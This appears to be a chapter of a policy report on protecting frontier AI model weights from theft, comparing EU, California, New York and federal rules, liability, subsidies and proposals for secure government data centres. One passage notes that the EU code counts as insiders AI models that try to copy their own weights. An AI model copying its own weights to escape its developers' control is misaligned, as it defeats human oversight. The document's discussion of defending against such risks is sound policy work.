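If developers underinvest in security because delays would lose them customers, a minimum standard for all developers helps by delaying their rivals equally. Liability helps if third parties would bear most of the harm from a theft, because it makes developers take that harm into account. A reporting duty deals with thefts that companies keep quiet about. Public money suits protection against theft by states, which may cost a company more than it could lose from a theft.

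The worked case from the Gordon-Loeb model gives a rough idea of how much each remedy could do. In that invented case, a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and other people $45 billion, and each dollar spent on security would add three dollars in friction costs. The table changes one condition at a time.

| Change | Company's best budget | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | $94 million | 15 percent |
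| Government pays half the security bill | $107 million | 14 percent |
| Government pays the whole security bill | $124 million | 13 percent |
| Rivals face the same delays, which removes two thirds of the friction | $174 million | 11 percent |
| Research doubles the protection that each dollar buys | $87 million | 11 percent |
| Company pays for a fifth of the harm to others | $224 million | 9 percent |
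| Company pays for all of the harm to others | $512 million | 5 percent |

Subsidies have little effect here. Even if security were free, the company would stop at $124 million, because beyond that point it would lose more from slower research than it would gain from the extra safety. Research into better security tools reduces the risk more than subsidies do, and the company spends less.

The effect of a subsidy depends on how much the security measure slows people down. If it slows nobody down, a subsidy covering half the cost would raise the budget from $287 million to $448 million. Governments should therefore subsidise measures like shielded buildings and tamperproof chips before rules about who may talk to whom.

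### Europe sets a level

The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet that duty. A developer that signs the code must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside criminals. The code describes the criminals as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

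That is almost word for word RAND's description of a crime syndicate, so the code's standard is close to SL3. The code does not name foreign states, but a developer must add any other attackers it expects given what its models can do, and a frontier developer would find it hard to honestly leave out states.

The code is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3. Its definition of insiders includes senior managers, planted recruits and AI models that try to copy their own weights. Anthropic has signed the code, but ASL-3 does not cover insiders who have access to the systems that process weights. These positions are consistent only if Anthropic has set a broader goal for European purposes, or if officials accept a narrow reading of "insider".

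The code then lists measures, most of which also appear in RAND's levels. A developer must keep a register of every device and location that holds weights, encrypt stored copies, limit output rates, run background checks, and review at least every six months who and what has access. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that mandates make companies treat security as a checklist, but it makes officials' job harder because they have to judge whether the replacement works.

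By the time a model goes on sale, its developer must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, an unredacted report on how the model's defences meet the stated goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. The code requires outside security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, so the AI Office will mostly read companies' own accounts of their security. The report will also arrive late, because a model is most worth stealing in the months before release.

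The reporting rule is much stronger. A developer must tell the AI Office about a theft of weights within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has yet been harmed. It must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code also comes closer than the other laws to regulating the budget itself. A signatory's directors must check whether the people who manage serious risks have enough staff, money and computing power, but the code gives no figures.

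A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly three to eight months, so the duty lapses at about the time theft stops being worthwhile. Developers of open-weight models have to guard their weights only until they publish them. Comparing models' capabilities is difficult because a closed model could trail on general benchmarks and still be the best available at breaking into networks.

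Signing the code is optional, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, examine models and order recalls. The act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, 3 percent is almost $2 billion, enough to change a security budget if the company thinks officials would notice a violation.

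### American states ask for a plan

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders. It does not set a level of security they must meet. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

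A developer could comply with the law by describing SL2 protection and providing it. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's 2025 decision to narrow ASL-3 would have been lawful under these rules. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they are less likely to violate a vague commitment.

The ban on false statements may matter more. A large developer that makes a materially misleading claim about how it carries out its framework faces a penalty, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The penalty gives outsiders some reason to believe specific claims, which helps careful developers stand out. But the law lets developers redact details to protect trade secrets or security, and it does not require an outside audit.

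California requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and used it quietly for spying, the developer would not have to report it, even if it detected the theft as it happened. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying theft, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state keeps the reports confidential and publishes anonymous summaries from 2027.

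The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about every eight minutes. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm.

Penalties of this size are consistent with a former OpenAI researcher's guess, reported in Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). He suspected that OpenAI's leaders expected the government to "at most slap them on the wrist" for bad security, but expected to lose everything if they fell behind. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

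New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill published by the New York State Senate uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes similar duties, and a theft of weights again counts as an incident only if death or injury follows.

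New York differs mainly in enforcement. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, which could one day include a security level. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and help fund the oversight, but the final version dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

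| Law | Does it set a level of security? | Who checks | Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | Yes, close to SL3 for those who follow the code | AI Office, mainly from the developer's own report | Yes, within five days under the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No, only a published plan | Attorney general, with no required audit | No | $1 million per violation |
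| New York's RAISE Act | No, only a published plan, though regulators may add rules | Department of Financial Services and attorney general, with no required audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. How much the audits help protect model weights will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only check whether a developer follows its own plan, a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

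None of these laws addresses algorithmic secrets in much detail, although the European code's definition of weight theft also covers "associated assets". This gap is reasonable because a stolen training method harms its owner far more directly than it harms the public, and a legal duty to compartmentalize research would hinder work more than any other security requirement.

### Washington's lighter touch

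No federal law sets a security level for the weights of commercial models. The nearest attempt was the AI diffusion framework, an export rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time and set security conditions for storing them abroad. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

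The rule cleverly let the government demand good security in return for permission to use foreign data centres, which developers wanted. But it did nothing to secure weights kept in the United States, where most weights presumably are. The Cipher Brief's opinion article on unreleased models suggested that the new administration work with industry on similar requirements.

Governments can also require better security through their contracts. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and to write them into contracts. These requirements affect only developers that want the Pentagon's business, and may protect only the copies of a model that the Pentagon uses.

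The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An external auditor could examine weight security, but a company could legally refuse to allow it.

The ratings of December 2026 renewed the argument. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Press accounts from the following day mention no new American rule in response.

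Developers say they cannot secure their models alone. Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that needs both government and industry, according to ProtoThema. Profit by Pakistan Today's *OpenAI seeks U.S. partnership to prevent AI technology leaks* (2025) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI called close work with the US government "critically important". These positions are compatible with Neuberger's, because a developer can reach SL3 with its own money and should not need an intelligence agency's help to count the copies of its weights, but it cannot issue security clearances or read classified intelligence.

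### Paying for harm to others

In the worked case, liability closes more of the gap than any subsidy because it targets the largest part of it. It also lets the company, which knows its own systems best, choose its security measures. In practice, though, a victim would struggle to win a lawsuit.

Suppose criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital. The hospital would have to show that the developer had been careless, that the criminals used the stolen copy, and that the attack would not have happened without it. The developer could reply that a free model with similar abilities was only months away, or that a state with a billion dollars would have beaten any defence. If victims could prove their case for only a fifth of the harm, the developer in the table would spend $224 million, less than half the amount that would be best for society.

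Courts could in theory correct for this by multiplying damages by five. But five times $45 billion is $225 billion, which no developer could be sure of paying, and a company cannot lose more than it has. For some of the worst outcomes, nobody would sue. If a foreign army used a stolen model to improve its weapons, the loss would fall on a whole country and might not become apparent for years.

Nuclear accident insurance could be a model for a partial solution. American law makes each reactor operator carry about $500 million of private insurance per site, and all operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion if an accident costs more. A similar fund for frontier developers would give each one a reason to care how well its rivals guard their weights. It would also slightly weaken each developer's incentive to protect its own weights, because the others would pay most of the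 cost.

Liability works better when the law also sets minimum security requirements. A hospital suing for damages would have a much easier case if it could point to a required measure that was missing than if it had to persuade a jury what good security looks like.

### What mandates have done elsewhere

The best evidence on reporting duties comes from US state laws that require companies to tell customers when their personal data is stolen. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. They used Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009. Because states passed their laws in different years, they could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not have one yet.

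That effect is real but modest, and it is not robust. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Part of the benefit may also have come from customers cancelling their cards after learning of a breach, a remedy that has no equivalent for a stolen model.

Rules can also steer money to the wrong security measures. Many of these laws excused companies from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted, which gave hospitals a reason to buy encryption software. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker's *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011) found that, from 2005 to 2008, American hospitals with encryption were no less likely to suffer a publicised loss of data, and were more likely to suffer one through fraud or lost equipment. Hospitals that expected trouble may have been the first to buy the software, so the study does not prove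 that encryption made matters worse. But encryption does not stop someone who has a password, and it may have made staff less careful.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach later had fewer failures than those that invested afterwards. The benefit was smaller when outside requirements had forced the investment. A company that chooses its own measures can start with its worst weakness instead of following a list that a regulator wrote for every company.

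Payment cards show that checklists are weak and liability is effective. Visa, Mastercard and other networks require shops to follow a common security standard. An assessor certified that the American retailer Target met the standard in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Compliance also slips between inspections. Among the organisations that Verizon assessed, the share that stayed compliant with every requirement fell from 55.4 percent in 2016 to 27.9 percent in 2019.

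In October 2015, the same networks began making American shops, instead of banks, bear the loss from counterfeit cards when the customer had a chip card but the shop had no chip reader. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by more than 70 percent within about three years at shops that had switched. There was no control group, and many criminals moved to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help. Still, the networks changed behaviour substantially by moving the loss to whoever could prevent it most cheaply.

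The rules for the North American electricity grid show how companies respond when they can decide what a rule covers. Under the first mandatory standards, each company identified its own "critical assets", and the duties applied only to those. In April 2009 the grid's standards body complained that only 29 percent of companies that owned or ran power stations had identified any. A later version of the standards set the asset categories instead of leaving the choice to companies. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rules reduced successful attacks, partly because such attacks are rare in North America.

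### What carries over to a few developers

These studies cover thousands of organisations and mostly attacks by ordinary criminals. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, too few for a similar study of weight theft. If six developers each had a 15 percent chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance of a year with no theft would be 38 percent. If a mandate halved each developer's risk, that chance would rise to 63 percent. A year or two without a theft would therefore be weak evidence that the mandate had worked, even if every theft became known.

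Regulators would have to rely on test attacks instead, and there are few enough companies to test each one thoroughly. An office with 50 experts could spend months inside each of six developers, which no card network could do for millions of shops.

An intelligence agency ordered to obtain a particular model will keep trying when it meets strong security, whereas a card thief who meets a chip reader tries another shop. If the agency would accept any frontier model, strong security at one developer will lead it to target whichever other developer has the weakest security, so a rule protects a country only if it covers every frontier developer.

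The grid's lesson about scope applies almost unchanged to AI developers. If each developer decides which insiders, copies and models the rules cover, some will leave out the inconvenient ones, as Anthropic did with its insiders. A mandate should set those boundaries in law and give developers more freedom to choose their security measures, which is roughly what the European code does.

Reporting duties also need to be paired with a duty to detect intruders, because a company that must report every theft it discovers has a reason not to look very hard. The European code requires software that detects intruders and a team that responds to its alerts, but California's law has no equivalent.

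### A stricter minimum

Arnold proposes three tiers of regulation based on a model's risk. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. The law would require developers of intermediate-risk models to disclose their safety tests and keep the weights and newest methods secret. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, classification of the models as state secrets, and federal vetting of staff. Tiers make sense because the value of security depends heavily on what a stolen model could do. If the harm to others in the worked case were $1 billion rather than $45 billion, a rule that forced the developer to raise its security spending from $94 million to $512 million would cost an extra $1.67 billion, including friction, to prevent about $635 million of losses.

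Opponents of regulation reply that developers already have strong reasons to protect their property, which is largely true up to SL3. But a legal minimum at SL3 would cost little for developers who would reach that level anyway, and it would stop them from dropping below it under pressure. The December ratings suggest that even OpenAI and Anthropic might still have some work to do.

Minimum security requirements burden small companies most. RAND's SL3 list calls for at least 24 security staff, who would cost about $12 million a year at $500,000 each. That is 2.4 percent of revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, even 200 staff would cost only about 0.15 percent. Strict rules could therefore protect the largest developers from competition, which gives those developers a reason to support the rules.

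Exempting small developers is risky because a start-up with no sales can still have a highly capable model, which makes it an attractive target. California exempts developers below the revenue threshold from publishing a security framework. They must still report incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. It would be better to apply the duty to any developer with a dangerous enough model and to help small developers with the cost, for instance by providing space in a secure data centre.

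The most influential objection in Washington is that security mandates would slow American developers down. A rule that applies to all of them removes the fear of falling behind another American company, but not a Chinese one. The objection is weak at SL3, where most of the measures govern how staff access the weights and do not affect how researchers share ideas. It is serious at SL5, where a developer might have to give up training across several sites or selling the model.

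Mandates could also encourage developers to publish their weights, because published weights no longer need guarding and a mandate makes guarding more costly. Most closed developers would lose far more in sales than they saved on security. But a strict rule might lead a company like Meta, which has tried both approaches, to publish a dangerous model, making it available to everyone at once. A security mandate therefore needs an accompanying rule about which models developers may publish, which is much more contentious.

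### Help that only governments can give

Sharing information is the cheapest way for the state to help. The Cipher Brief's article proposes classified briefings for developers on foreign attempts against them, modelled on those that other critical industries receive. It also recommends that the president declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for supporting it, and suggests a centre where developers would share warnings. The Senate's bipartisan working group on AI had already endorsed such a centre.

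Sharing warnings is especially useful to companies that use the same cloud providers, software and suppliers. If one developer finds spying tools on a type of network card, the others can check their own cards the same day. Briefings cost little, but they only help a company that has someone with the security clearance to hear them and enough staff to act on them.

Vetting is harder. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) write in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a standard government background check can take months or even years. They add that, by some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and that many of them might never pass. Harris and Harris consider the large share of Chinese citizens in American laboratories a major risk because Beijing can pressure their relatives at home. But excluding them all would lose people the research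 depends on.

A developer can avoid most of this dilemma by vetting only the people who need direct access to the weights. Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the SL5 rules would affect only small groups. The government could prioritize clearances for 50 people, but clearing several thousand would take years and drive many of them away.

People with security clearance can still betray that trust later, as the NSA contractor Edward Snowden did when he copied a huge number of secret files. Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer afterwards, said it began to treat every employee as a possible risk. It required two people to approve sensitive actions, watched for unusual behaviour and ordered independent audits. An AI developer could adopt all three measures without help from the state.

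### The SL5 sprint

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published the most detailed proposal for public spending. It calls for a national effort, led by the White House, to make SL5 possible within two to three years. It justifies public money with the familiar argument about competition and harm to others. For example, a company has little commercial reason to search its model for a back door that a foreign power might have hidden there for use in a future war, because the back door would not hurt its profits in peacetime.

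The proposal's best feature is its aim of "optionality", which means having the tools ready without having to use them. Developing a tamperproof chip doesn't slow researchers down, and the government can decide later which models need it. But a defence nobody has used tends not to work the first time, and developers might treat the option as a reason to put off improvements they could make now.

The work falls into five areas:

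- **Hardware.** Federal agencies would fund chips that resist physical tampering, pass on some of the government's own anti-tamper technology and build test sites for attacking AI hardware. The Commerce Department would trace where each component comes from.
- **Software.** The NSA would share techniques for finding flaws in the programs that developers depend on. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would work on rewriting insecure code and on mathematical proofs that a program does what it should.
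- **People.** Agencies would design faster vetting, perhaps with changes to employment law. The nuclear industry already has special rules of this kind.
- **Buildings.** The government would study, test and then build extremely secure data centres.
- **Operations.** The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed flaws, physical entry and insiders' passwords. Developers would have to repair serious weaknesses quickly.

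There is a clear case for publicly funding most of the research. A secure chip design, for example, helps every developer, so no single developer can recover its full value. In the worked case, better tools also helped more than money did. The quarterly attacks would provide realistic tests that no commercial team can.

The Institute for Progress expects full-scale data centres, the most expensive part of its proposal, to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The proposal doesn't break down this figure, which probably overstates the cost of security because any large data centre needs chips, power and cooling. If a secure centre cost $30 billion and an ordinary one of the same size cost $25 billion, security would account for $5 billion.

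In the worked case, cutting the chance of theft from 15 to 5 percent would prevent $5 billion of expected losses across everyone affected. Protecting one such model would roughly justify the extra $5 billion, but not $30 billion if the building then stood half empty. The case for construction therefore depends on whether developers would use the building.

The proposal deals with this risk by starting small. Pilot sites would run finished models but not train them, while engineers tested the security and staff learned the routines. The sites could also take in a model that proved more dangerous than expected after training. This would meet the most urgent need without requiring the government to guess years ahead which developer will build such a model.

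### Moving the work into a government project

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and special forces soldiers, and concluded that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer. Many of their sources are anonymous and they redacted parts of the report, so outsiders can't check the claim. Their broader finding, that developers could not stop a determined state, agrees with Anthropic's own admissions.

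They also argue that in any large programme, few people will be willing to pay for extreme security until AI has obvious military importance, and by then it will be too late to redesign chips or replace Chinese components. They suggest that the United States may need to begin work within months on a fully secure one-gigawatt data centre, and they examine how a national project could own, fund and protect the most advanced research.

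Concentrating frontier development in one project would reduce the number of targets. If six developers each have an independent 15 percent chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is 62 percent. A single project with a 5 percent chance would be far safer, assuming it achieved SL5. But all the weights and algorithmic secrets would then be in one place, and governments lose secrets too, as the Fuchs and Snowden cases showed.

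Staffing may be the greatest practical obstacle. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told Tschirhart and Stockton that if the government sent engineers to rural North Dakota, they would go to work at a start-up instead. The wartime project at Los Alamos did not have to compete with private companies working on the same problem and paying far more.

State control also creates a danger that private theft does not, because a single person or small group could use a government's monopoly on very powerful AI unchallenged. Harris and Harris themselves warn that such a monopoly would need checks comparable to those on nuclear weapons. Nobody has yet designed such checks. Until someone does, a government can protect the most dangerous models by offering developers a secure place to keep them, without taking charge of the research.
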